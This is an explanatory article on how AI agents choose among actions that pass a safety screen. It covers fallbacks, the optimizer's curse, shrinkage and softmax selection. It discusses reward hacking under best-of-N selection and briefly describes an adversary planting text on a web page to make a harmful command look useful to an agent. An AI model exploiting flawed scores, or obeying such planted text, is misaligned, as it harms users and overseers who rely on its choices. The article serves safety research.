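# Softmax, Quantile and Aspiration-Based Choice Among Screened AI Actions

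## Screening actions first, then choosing one

An AI agent that controls a robot arm, doses a drug or runs commands on a computer must choose one action at every step. Some proposed designs divide this choice into two stages. The agent first tests the safety of every action it is considering and discards those that fail, then picks one of the rest. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) gives the general form, in which the agent filters actions through whichever constraints apply in the situation, then maximises softer preferences, such as helpfulness or style, over the actions that remain.

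In the second stage, the agent usually takes the action that looks best. This is the right rule if the agent's estimates are accurate, but both the estimates and the safety test can be wrong. Softer rules aim to limit the damage from such errors. Under softmax choice, the agent draws an action at random, with better-looking actions more likely. A quantilizer draws at random from the top-ranked fraction of a reference distribution. An aspiration-based agent aims for a result that is good enough rather than the best one.

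### The parts of a two-stage agent

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a robot controller with all the usual parts. At each step, the controller generates 8 or 16 *candidate actions*, each a short sequence of movements lasting up to two seconds. Some come from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Others come from a conventional motion planner or a library of stock skills such as grasping and retreating. A learned model predicts how far each candidate would advance the task and how likely the robot is to collide, get stuck or fail. A separate, fixed program checks every candidate against the robot's physical limits and surroundings, and removes any that break a constraint. The robot carries out only the first part of the best-rated remaining candidate,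 then repeats the procedure.

The fixed program is the *screen*, a test that removes candidates before the agent chooses. The learned predictions supply the *score*, the agent's estimate of how good an action is for its task. Zhong and his co-authors compute the scores before they apply the screen, but the order doesn't affect the outcome because a high score can't override the screen in their system. Even large errors in the learned model can only reorder the actions that pass. They acknowledge that the screen relies on a model of the robot and its surroundings, so its guarantee doesn't cover a payload that nobody modelled or a blind spot in the sensors.

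An action's *true value* v(a) is how good it really is, including effects that its score u(a) leaves out. The agent does not know the true value when it chooses, so it has to rely on the score. The *argmax* rule picks the action with the highest score from S, the set of candidates that pass the screen. The designer wants the action in S with the highest true value, which may not be the one with the highest score.

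Some choice rules also need a *base distribution*, which is a reference distribution over actions. It could give, for example, the probability that a trusted human or an existing model would take each action. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* lists it as the first ingredient of a quantilizer. When an agent samples its candidates from a trained model, that model can serve as the base distribution, and every sample then carries equal weight.

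Screening actions first prevents a high score from making up for danger, at least for the dangers that the test detects. A designer could instead subtract a penalty for danger from the score, but Zhou and colleagues object that a single sum allows trades that nobody should accept, such as excusing a privacy violation because the answer is helpful.

### A floor under human power

Most screens test for physical dangers such as collisions. A more ambitious screen would test whether an action reduces people's power over their own future. Heitzig and Potham (2026) develop a measure of human power in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. One possible use they mention is to constrain an agent that is optimising something else, so that long-term human power must not decrease over time, or must not fall below its starting value.

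The measure starts from one person and a long list of goals they might have, where a goal is any condition of the world, such as being at home by evening. The agent does not need to know which goals the person actually holds. For each goal, it uses a model of human behaviour that allows for mistakes to estimate the probability that the person would attain the goal if they tried, with a discount for delay. It then squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2. (Any exponent above 1 satisfies Heitzig and Potham's axioms; they argue that 2 is the natural choice.) Someone who can choose among k goals, and is sure to attain whichever they choose, has log₂ k bits of power, so two such goals give one bit and eight give three. Heitzig and Potham write in an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025),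 that the measure "basically counts the effective number of goals a human can achieve".

Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to outcomes that can be reached reliably. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1² + 1² = 2, which is one bit. A choice between two coin tosses makes four outcomes reachable, each with probability one half, and gives 4 × ¼ = 1, which is zero bits.

Long-term power combines these figures across all people, future times and possible ways the future may unfold. The people with the least power count most. Suppose two people have one bit each. At any permitted setting of the weights, from a certain strength of inequality aversion upwards, no gain to the second person can make up for the first person losing their bit.

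An older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, measures in bits how much a person's actions influence future states, without considering the person's goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that empowerment and capability-based human power can differ greatly. For example, a control panel with many dials can give a person enormous influence over things that are irrelevant to all of their possible goals. They do not claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

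To use the measure as a screen, an agent would predict the results of each candidate action and discard those that take long-term power below the floor. If the floor is the starting value, the agent may later reverse gains in people's power, whereas a ban on any decrease raises the floor with every gain. Heitzig and Potham warn that such a constraint may be infeasible. A storm or an epidemic can reduce people's power whatever the agent does, and then every candidate fails, including doing nothing. The two also expect the measure to miss some subtle aspects of power and the agent's model of the world to contain errors. A screen built on the measure would have both faults. In their own analysis, the agent instead softly maximises human power.

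### Filters in sequence

SatisfIA, a research project that Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that do not maximise. One of its proposals is a chain of filters that each use a *safety loss*, a number that is larger the more worrying an action looks. One loss measures how much disorder the agent could cause after the action, and another measures how far the world would end up from its initial state.

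The first filter keeps the actions whose loss is in the lowest 10% of the range between the lowest and highest losses among the candidates. If the losses run from 0.2 to 0.7, the cut-off is 0.25. Each of the designer's other losses, except the last, then filters the remaining actions in turn. The agent uses the last loss to draw one of the actions still left by *softmin*, with probability proportional to exp(−β × loss). Actions with a lower loss are more likely to be drawn, and β controls how much more likely.

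Filtering by one loss after another limits how far a good score on one loss can make up for a bad score on another, whereas a plain sum sets no such limit. The final random draw is a hedge, because the project's researchers think any list of safety losses will probably leave something out. One of their toy problems gives some support for this worry. An agent has a week to come home with fourteen apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. The researchers tried two simple losses, each meant to prevent a kind of extreme action, but neither did. Minimising the first made the agent harvest six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third. Minimising the second made it idle for four days and then harvest two, six and six over the last three.

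The action with the least loss always passes the relative cut-off, so the filter always leaves at least one action, even when every candidate is terrible. The cut-off also depends on the worst candidate. If nine candidates have losses from 0.01 to 0.10, the cut-off is 0.019 and most of them probably fail. Adding a tenth candidate with a loss of 1 raises the cut-off to 0.109, so all nine pass even though their losses haven't changed.

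*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that follow norms, describes screening actions by one criterion at a time, in order of priority, with a fixed threshold for each. If no action meets a threshold, the agent keeps the actions that do best on that criterion and moves on to the next. According to the thesis, the choice of threshold may be somewhat arbitrary.

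### Keeping only the actions predicted to be safe

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the simplest of these screens on a simulated robot. At each decision, a vision-language-action model proposes up to 75 candidates. A physics simulator predicts the next five control steps for each candidate and counts the violations of safety constraints, such as contact with an obstacle or a simulated human hand. "Safety-first" selection keeps only the candidates with no predicted violation and takes the one with the highest task score.

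The study's main experiments instead used a weighted sum that counted safety and task progress equally. Under that rule, the robot can take an action despite a predicted violation if the progress outweighs the penalty. Khattar and colleagues call this an *accepted* unsafe choice. Safety-first selection rules out such choices, which can otherwise occur even when every prediction is correct.

When the prediction is a probability rather than a count, the screen needs a threshold. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that gives insulin to simulated patients. For each possible dose, it estimates the near-term risk of dangerous blood sugar. It discards doses whose risk exceeds a set threshold and chooses the most valuable of the rest.

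### When nothing passes

Any screen with an absolute standard can reject every candidate. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, measured how often this happens to a simulated robot arm, using an exact copy of the simulator as the screen so its predictions had no error. The robot's default action was unsafe at only a small share of decisions, but at 43% of those decisions on one set of tasks and 44% on another, none of 64 candidates was safe. No choice rule helps then, so the agent needs a fallback.

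The simplest fallback is to do nothing. Safety-first selection takes no action when no candidate passes, although Khattar and colleagues did not test whether stopping would have been safe. No candidate passed at 268 decisions with five candidates, at 3 with thirty, and at none with fifty or more. The low counts are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because the simulator in that test had errors, and an error can let an unsafe candidate pass. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* (2026), a paper on supervising drones, always includes a "no-op" in the permitted set. The no-op adds no correction to the command already in force.

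Doing nothing can be a poor choice when the screen rejects an action. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot arm carrying a conductive object past a charged battery, where coming close to both terminals at once could cause a short circuit. When the screen rejected a movement, holding still lowered the task completion rate by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with backing away, and did not reduce the hazard. Two other fallbacks, which changed the rejected command as little as possible, left considerably more hazard than backing away did.

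Another option is to take the least dangerous action available. The insulin controller gives the dose with the lowest predicted risk and ignores value. The same rule would suit an agent that must keep human power above a minimum: if events made that minimum unreachable, the agent would take whichever action loses the least human power. This option means carrying out an action that has failed the screen.

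Zhong and colleagues have the robot try several responses in order. It first tries a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance. If that fails, it reverses to the last position from which some candidate passed. Next it generates a larger and more varied set of candidates over a shorter horizon, and finally it asks a human to take over. An agent that works through language has milder options. Zhou and colleagues list asking for clarification, admitting uncertainty, requesting confirmation, refusing, and passing the matter to a person. They recommend the same responses when the agent cannot tell whether a constraint holds.

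Fallbacks can account for much of a screened agent's safety. Bolla tested a version of the system that never compared the other candidates. When the default looked unsafe, it tried two stock motions, a lift and a lift away from the nearest object. Its safety rate came within 0.8 and 3.5 percentage points of the full system's on the two sets of tasks. Zhong and colleagues want designers to report how often a robot uses its fallbacks, because a robot that stops constantly may be safe but useless.

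### Errors that get past the screen

When some candidates do pass, two kinds of mistake can affect the choice among them. The first is a *missed unsafe action*, a dangerous action that the screen lets through. In the robot study, the faulty simulator predicts no violation for such an action, but the accurate one shows a violation. The second is giving a safe action too high a score. For example, the robot harms nobody but knocks the apple off the table while reaching for it.

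Better hazard prediction reduces the first mistake, and better estimates of task progress reduce the second. A screen can also reject a safe action, which lowers performance but does no direct harm. A screen's accuracy is harder to establish than it seems. Bolla trained models to predict danger and measured the chance that a model rates a random unsafe case as riskier than a random safe one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The models scored up to 0.864 on cases pooled from many situations, but only 0.551 to 0.560 on candidate actions within a single situation. A model with no information about the candidate action did as well as any of them on the pooled test. The pooled score reflects how dangerous the situation is, but a screen has to distinguish between actions within the same situation.

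Neither mistake has any effect until the agent chooses the action in question. Under argmax, the agent takes a missed unsafe action only if no other action scores higher, and it is certain to take the action if it has the highest score.

For example, suppose ten actions pass the screen, with scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and the base distribution gives each a weight of one tenth. Each action is worth its score, except the one scored 10, which is really worth −10. The −10 may represent either a hazard that the screen missed or a harmless action that goes badly wrong at its task. Argmax always picks the action scored 10 and gets −10, while the action scored 9 would have brought 9.

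## Why the best-scoring action may be an error, and what randomising can do about it

In the example of ten actions, the one bad action also had the highest score. This is less of a coincidence than it looks, because an action can rank first either by being good or by having a score that is too high. An agent that always takes the top action therefore tends to pick actions with inflated scores. Economists call the same effect in auctions the *winner's curse*, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and overpay. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that it also affects analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate.

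### How far the top score overstates

Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value are right on average, with independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) errors. The errors have standard deviation σ, a measure of their typical size. The highest of the three estimates then averages 0.85σ. This overstatement grows with the number of candidates, because the largest of many errors tends to be larger than the largest of a few. It averages 1.54σ for 10 candidates and 2.51σ for 100. The growth is slow, since the average for N candidates can't exceed σ√(2 ln N).

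The effect weakens as the options' true values move further apart, since a clearly better option can come first without a favourable error in its estimate. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options whose true values are equally spaced. With a spacing of one σ, the top estimate is 0.54σ too high on average, and the best option comes first 73% of the time. With a spacing of three σ, the figures are 0.07σ and 98%. The original paper gave 0.22σ instead of 0.54σ, which made the effect seem to weaken faster than it does.

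An action with an inflated score can still be a good choice, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). Suppose the candidates' true values also follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then, on average, half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is real and half is error. The top scorer of 10 candidates is worth an average of 1.09σ more than a typical candidate, and the top scorer of 100 is worth 1.77σ more. The agent should expect its chosen action to be worth less than its score, but argmax is still the best rule here, and it does better with more candidates.

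The choice itself gets worse when some scores are much less reliable than others, because the least reliable scores crowd the top of the ranking. *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, works through an example in which each action's score has a Gaussian error whose typical size varies at random from action to action. The expected true value is highest at moderately high scores and falls back towards the average at extreme scores, because an action can hardly get an extreme score without a huge error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimising an imperfect measure backfires depends critically on how often very large errors occur.

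### Why a screen does not remove the problem

A screen removes many bad candidates, but the agent still takes the highest-scoring one that remains. Suppose 10% of candidates are unsafe, and the screen catches 90% of those and passes every safe one. Out of every 100 candidates, an average of 90 safe ones and one unsafe one will pass.

How often the agent picks an unsafe action that the screen missed depends on how it scores actions. If scores are unrelated to safety, the agent picks a missed unsafe action about once in 91 choices, however many candidates it considers. If missed unsafe actions always outscore safe ones, the agent picks one whenever at least one passes the screen. With N candidates, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 10% for 10 candidates and 63% for 100. A screen that catches 99 in 100 unsafe actions lowers the probability for 100 candidates to 10%, but for 1,000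 candidates it is again 63%.

Real agents probably fall between these extremes. One mistake can corrupt both the screen and the score. For example, if a simulator places a glass ten centimetres from its real position, a path straight through the glass looks both clear and short. Some dangerous shortcuts really are faster, so their high task scores are accurate. Khattar and colleagues found that as the number of candidates grew, their simulated robot chose more unsafe actions that the screen had missed. They note that no rule based on the simulator's own predictions can filter these actions out, because the simulator predicts that they are safe.

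### The case for randomising

An agent that drew evenly from the survivors would pick a missed unsafe action about once in 91 choices even in the extreme case, whether it had 10 candidates or 1,000. The general argument for drawing at random has five premises:

1. Some actions that pass the screen are much worse than their scores, and the agent can't tell which.
2. These actions are more common at the top of the ranking than among the survivors as a whole.
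3. Most survivors with decent scores really are decent.
4. A bad action does far more harm than the agent would lose by taking a decent action instead of the best one.
5. The agent can't reliably correct the scores before it chooses.

If all five hold, the agent should spread its choice over many decent actions, so that no single error decides the outcome. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, apply this reasoning to language models that sample several answers and select one by its score. They describe softer selection as a hedge against the winner's curse, because selecting too strongly for high scores can make the answers worse while their scores keep rising.

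If the action scored 10 in the ten-action example is really worth −10, an even draw over all ten gets 3.5 on average, while argmax gets −10. If the score is right, the even draw gets 5.5 on average and argmax gets 10, so hedging loses 4.5. The even draw does better than argmax on average if the chance of the error is above 25%.

### The objection from expected value

An agent that knows the chance of the error can do better than either. It should take the action scored 10 if the chance is below 5%, and the action scored 9 if it is above. The even draw is not the best option at any chance of error.

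This is true of lotteries in general. Suppose the agent takes action a with probability p(a). The expected value of the lottery is the sum of p(a) × E[v(a)] over all actions, where E[v(a)] is the value the agent expects from action a. That sum is a weighted average, and an average can't exceed its largest member. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, calls this the Bayesian argument against randomisation. Once an agent has probabilities for everything that might affect the outcome, a lottery can tie with the best action but never beat it. (Icard does find an exception for agents with limited memory.)

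Choosing in proportion to one's confidence has the same flaw. If 70% of the cards in a pack are blue and the rest are red, someone who always bets on blue is right on 70% of cards, while someone who bets on blue at random 70% of the time, and on red otherwise, is right on only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, uses such a pack to cast doubt on an algorithm that follows each of several experts with probability proportional to the expert's weight.

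The objection is to the fifth premise. A Bayesian agent would correct its scores for everything it knows about errors, including the winner's curse, and then choose the action with the highest corrected score. The AISC team agree that this is optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs.

An agent may not have such beliefs. Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that the world is far more complicated than any probability distribution an agent can explicitly use, so the correction will be somewhat wrong too. Spreading probability over many possible goals gives limited protection. If the true goal has less than half the weight, the agent may sacrifice it completely for a gain on the others. A reply to Demski's essay points out that this is less likely if a large loss on any one goal counts heavily. An agent that maximises a faulty correction is still maximising an imperfect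 proxy. The AISC team describe this as the same problem one level up, but hope that the correction at least makes it smaller.

### The reply from worst-case reasoning

Suppose an adversary can attach a loss C to one of N actions, after seeing the agent's rule but before the agent draws. If the rule always picks the same action, the adversary attaches the loss to it and the agent loses C. If the agent draws each action with probability 1/N, the expected loss is C/N wherever the adversary puts it. No rule can guarantee a smaller expected loss, because every rule gives at least one action a probability of 1/N or more. Randomising protects the agent only if the adversary must act before seeing the result of the draw, since otherwise the adversary could always attach the loss to the chosen action.

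An even draw over all the actions ignores their scores, which is wasteful if the scores are mostly right. In the example of ten actions, suppose each action is worth its score, except that an adversary may subtract 20 from one of them. Argmax guarantees 10 − 20 = −10, while an even draw over all ten guarantees 5.5 − 2 = 3.5 in expectation. An even draw over the top six gives the best possible guarantee, which is 7.5 − 3.3 = 4.2 in expectation. Quantilizers build on this idea of drawing at random from the high-scoring actions.

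This does not contradict the Bayesian argument, which assumes that how the agent chooses has no effect on what the world is like. Icard notes that an adversary who learns the agent's rule beforehand breaks that assumption.

An agent that doesn't trust any single set of probabilities can also reason from the worst case, even without an adversary. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, gives the example of a traveller who can book a tight flight connection or a slower, safer one. The traveller knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20% and 70%. Suppose the tight connection is worth 1 without a delay and 0 with one, and the safe connection is worth 0.2 without a delay and 0.8 with one. The tight connection's expected value is lowest, at 0.30, when the chance of delay is 70%, and the safe connection's is lowest, at 0.32, when the chance is 20%. A coin flip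 between them has an expected value of at least 0.46, because the two options do badly at opposite ends of the range. A traveller who wants the highest guaranteed expected value should therefore prefer the coin flip to either connection alone.

Zollman also points out a problem with this rule. Once the coin has landed on the tight connection, the traveller is guaranteed 0.30 and would rather flip again or switch to the safe connection. An AI agent following the same rule has to commit to its first draw. If it can reconsider after each draw, it may make the fixed choice that the lottery was meant to avoid.

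### Whether real errors are like an adversary's

Some errors come from an adversary, who might plant text on a web page so that a harmful command looks useful to an agent that runs commands on a computer. A fixed rule is easy to exploit if the attacker can study the agent, which is why Demski thinks that dealing with adversaries seems to require randomising. But the figure of C/N assumes that the attacker can spoil only one action. An attacker who can spoil half the actions causes an expected loss of C/2.

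With many other errors, we don't know which action is affected. Suppose one of the ten actions is really worth −10, and each is equally likely to be the bad one. Any fixed choice has a 10% chance of being bad, and so does a uniform random draw. Argmax averages 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 and the random draw averages 3.95, so randomising loses about four points without making the agent any safer.

Repeating the decision can make randomising more dangerous. If the same action stays bad over ten decisions, an agent with a fixed choice has a 10% chance of taking it every time and a 90% chance of never taking it. An agent that draws afresh each time has a 65% chance of taking it at least once. That risk may be acceptable if the harm is small and people can correct the agent after seeing it, but drawing afresh is much worse than a fixed choice if one bad action does irreversible damage.

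The winner's curse falls between these cases. No adversary places the errors, but searching for high scores tends to select them, so the top action is more likely to be bad than a typical action that passed screening. The adversary model exaggerates this by assuming that the worst error is always on the action the agent is most likely to choose. Randomising helps to the extent that errors are concentrated among the top-scoring actions and the agent can't correct for them. If the agent knows which scores to distrust, it can avoid those actions without randomising.

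Errors that many actions share are harder to hedge against. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Sven Neth examines one source of them, scores that leave out something valuable. In one of Neth's examples, the true value is x + y, but the score counts only x. Both draw on the same limited resources, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. An agent that starts from x = y = 3, with a true value of 6, and maximises its score will end at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a true value of 4.25. The score has no noise, but every action near the top leaves little room for y, so a random draw from the very highest scorers would have nearly the same fault.

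Backing off further, to x = 4, can help because it leaves room for y = 2, which would bring the true value back to 6. But actions with y = 2 and y = 0 get the same score, so the result depends on where the candidates come from. Many will probably have a high y if they resemble what a trusted human would do, but there is no reason to expect that if they come from a search for high x.

### When most of the survivors are bad

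The chance that an even draw picks a bad action equals the share of survivors that are bad. If eight out of ten survivors are bad, that chance is 80%. Argmax may do better in that case if the scores still carry some information about which two are good.

The third premise, that most decent-looking survivors are decent, therefore depends on the source of the candidates and on the screen, and it can fail suddenly. In Bolla's tests, a simulated robot arm often reached situations in which none of its 64 candidates was safe. An imperfect screen would still pass a few of them, and every survivor would be unsafe. Generating more candidates from the same source doesn't help an even draw, because the proportion of bad ones stays the same on average. The agent needs a better screen, a better source of candidates or a safe fallback.

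### Correcting the scores instead

Two remedies for the winner's curse keep argmax and change the scores. Luke Muehlhauser recommends Smith and Winkler's own remedy in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). The agent combines each score with what it knew about such actions beforehand, which pulls extreme scores towards the average. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. If true values follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the score u(a) has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σₐ, the shrunk score is

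m + τ² / (τ² + σₐ²) × (u(a) − m).

The less reliable a score is, the more of its distance from the mean it loses. The other remedy is *pessimistic scoring*, which ranks actions by u(a) − kσₐ, where kσₐ is a penalty for uncertainty and a larger k means more caution.

The remedies can lead to different choices from each other and from the raw scores. Suppose a robot can grasp a cup in three ways, and the true values of grasps have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

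| Grasp | Score | Typical error (σₐ) | Shrunk score | Pessimistic score (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New grasp | 10 | 4 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Variant of a stock grasp | 8 | 2 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Stock grasp | 6 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 5 |

Argmax on the raw scores picks the new grasp, shrinkage picks the variant and pessimism picks the stock grasp. If the assumptions behind the shrunk scores are right, those scores are the true expected values, and choosing the stock grasp over the variant loses about 0.6 on average. In return, the result is more predictable, because the stock grasp's true value typically lies within 0.5 of its shrunk score, compared with 1.4 for the variant. Pessimism is therefore open to the same objection as randomising, since both accept a lower expected value in exchange for protection.

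If all the scores are equally reliable, neither remedy changes their order, so argmax picks the same action. Shrinkage can still matter when the agent compares that action with an option whose value it knows, such as doing nothing. Ten worthless actions with errors of size σ will have a top score of about 1.54σ. An agent that trusts this score will act even if doing nothing is worth σ. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes estimating the chosen option's value accurately from avoiding an inferior option. The best correction depends on which of these the decision-maker cares about.

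Shrinkage also needs probability distributions (pdfs) that an agent may not have. Yakov Ben-Haim's lecture slides *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) describe the Bayesian remedy and object, "where do you get these pdf's?" Ben-Haim's alternative is to look for an option that stays good enough even if the estimates are badly off. Companies that run many online experiments can estimate the distributions from past results, but an agent in an unfamiliar situation has less evidence to use. Even with past results, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), shrinkage is sensitive to the assumed distribution of true values, arguably more so when the analyst looks only at the winners. They reduce this problem by adjusting the amount of shrinkage separately for each experiment.

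Pessimistic scoring does not need the distribution of true values, but it still needs σₐ for each action. Khattar and colleagues mention a similar penalty in work on language models, though they did not test one on their robot. Pessimistic scoring can fail when a score is wrong but σₐ is small. If a simulator has a glass in the wrong place, it may give a path through the glass's real position a high score and a small σₐ, and that path then stays at the top under either remedy. A random draw would still have some chance of avoiding it. An agent can also correct its scores first and then apply a softer rule than argmax.

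## Softmax choice: probability rises with the score

Under softmax choice, the agent draws one action at random from S, the set of candidates that pass the screen. It draws action a with probability

p(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / Σ exp(β × u(b)),

where the sum runs over every action b in S. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the rule approaches argmax. Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Approximation*, trace the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to a model of choice that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959.

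Suppose three actions pass the screen, with scores of 10, 9 and 6:

| Score | Probability at β = 0.5 | Probability at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 88% |
| 9 | 35% | 12% |
| 6 | 8% | 0.03% |
| Expected score | 9.34 | 9.88 |

The choice probabilities depend only on differences between scores, because the odds of choosing a over b are exp(β × (u(a) − u(b))). Adding 100 to every score therefore does not change them. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the scores is known. An action that scores 1/β higher than another is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

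### Two derivations

The formula follows from a trade-off between a high expected score and an unpredictable choice. The usual measure of unpredictability is *entropy*, H(p) = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and ln N when it draws evenly from N actions. Suppose the agent sets its probabilities to maximise

Σ p(a) u(a) + H(p)/β.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total. This requires u(a) − ln p(a)/β to be the same for every action, and only the softmax probabilities meet this condition. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) interpret this kind of trade-off as the problem of a decision-maker whose computation uses up resources. If computation uses none, the decision-maker maximises expected utility.

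The second derivation starts from a base distribution p₀. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the agent's probabilities depart from it:

D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p₀(a)).

The divergence D(p‖p₀) is zero if p and p₀ match, and large if the agent often takes actions that are rare under p₀. An agent that maximises its expected score minus D(p‖p₀)/β chooses each action with probability proportional to p₀(a) × exp(β × u(a)). If p₀ is uniform, D(p‖p₀) equals ln N − H(p), so the agent follows the plain softmax rule.

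A base distribution can change the outcome a great deal. Suppose a trusted human would take the actions scored 10, 9 and 6 with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. At β = 0.5, the agent takes them with probabilities of 28%, 50% and 22%. An action that the human would never take has probability zero, whatever its score.

Developers use the same KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to get high scores from a *reward model*, a network that predicts human ratings. Sampling exactly from the resulting distribution is impractical when each action is a whole answer, because the sum in the denominator would cover every possible text. Khalaf and colleagues describe an approximation called *soft best-of-N*, in which the agent samples N answers from the base model and picks one by applying plain softmax to their scores. Multiplying by p₀ in this softmax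 would count it twice, because the sampling step already accounts for it.

### How much score the agent gives up

The expected score under softmax choice is at most ln(N)/β below the highest score. Softmax maximises expected score plus H(p)/β, and argmax achieves the highest score with zero entropy, so softmax's expected score is lower by at most H(p)/β, which is never more than ln(N)/β.

For the three actions above, the guaranteed maximum loss is 2.2 at β = 0.5, and the actual loss is 0.66. At β = 2 the figures are 0.55 and 0.12. The gap narrows when there are many poor actions and only a few good ones. If one action has a score of 10 and a thousand others have a score of 0, an agent with β = 0.5 takes the good one only 13% of the time, because the small probabilities of the thousand poor actions add up.

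By the same argument, the loss with a base distribution p₀ is at most ln(1/p₀(a))/β, where a is the top-scoring action. This bound is therefore weak when the base distribution rarely produces that action.

An average can hide an occasional terrible draw, so a designer may also want to know how often the agent falls far short. The answer comes from differential privacy, the study of how to publish facts about a data set without exposing any one person's record. Researchers in that field use softmax choice under the name *exponential mechanism*. *Concentration Bounds for High Sensitivity Functions Through Differential Privacy* (2017) gives a bound which, in the notation used here, is

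P(score is at least g below the highest) ≤ N × exp(−βg).

Each action g or more points below the best has at most exp(−βg) times the best action's probability. There are fewer than N such actions, so the chance of drawing one is at most N exp(−βg). With β = 2, the chance of drawing an action 5 or more points below the best is at most 0.05% with 10 candidates and 4.5% with 1,000. *Deciding Accuracy of Differential Privacy Schemes* (2020) gives another form of the bound, which it credits to Dwork and Roth's textbook *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014). In that form, the chance of falling short of the best score by (ln N + t)/β or more is at most exp(−t).

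These bounds all concern the score. They place no limit on how bad the chosen action really is.

### What happens when a score is wrong

Privacy researchers like the rule because small changes in the scores change the probabilities only slightly. One person's record can shift each score only slightly, so an observer learns little about that person from the result. Small scoring errors have a limited effect for the same reason. If every score is off by at most δ, every probability is within a factor of exp(2βδ) of its value under accurate scores.

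Epasto and colleagues prove that no rule with the same guarantee on expected score can have probabilities more stable than softmax's by more than a constant factor. They also prove that no rule that is stable in this sense can guarantee that actions scoring far below the top are never taken. They construct a different rule that does guarantee this, by giving zero probability to any action more than a set distance below the highest score. This rule's probabilities still change gradually, but an action's probability can rise from zero, so the ratio between its old and new probabilities has no limit.

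If only one action's score is wrong, overstating it by δ multiplies that action's odds against the others by exp(βδ). At β = 0.2, an overstatement of 1 multiplies the odds by 1.2, an overstatement of 5 by 2.7, an overstatement of 20 by 55, and an overstatement of 50 by about 22,000. Errors that are small compared with 1/β therefore change the odds only slightly, but the rule gives no protection if errors can be arbitrarily large.

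The table uses the earlier example of ten actions with scores from 1 to 10. The second-to-last column gives the expected true value if the action scored 10 is really worth −10, and the last column gives it if every score is right.

| Rule | Chance of taking the action scored 10 | Value if it is worth −10 | Value if all scores are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 100% | −10 | 10 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 63% | −3.2 | 9.4 |
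| Softmax, β = 0.2 | 21% | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| Even draw (β = 0) | 10% | 3.5 | 5.5 |

At β = 0.2, softmax avoids most of the damage even though the score is wrong by 20 points, because the bad action scores only one point higher than any other action. If the bad action scored 30 instead, the agent would take it 94% of the time. The probability of taking an action depends on its lead over the others, and the harm it would do matters only if the score reflects it. Softmax is therefore most useful when the screen misses an unsafe action that scores about as high as several safe ones.

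One precaution is to limit the range of the scores. If they can differ by at most w, no action's probability can exceed exp(βw) / (exp(βw) + N − 1). With 100 candidates, scores between 0 and 1, and β = 3, the limit is 17%. The drawback is that the agent can't distinguish an outstanding action from a good one if both would score above the cap.

### Rare, enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when a KL penalty is enough to protect an agent with faulty scores. Their answer depends on how common very large errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. It is *light-tailed* if that probability shrinks at least as fast as some exponential, as with a bell curve.

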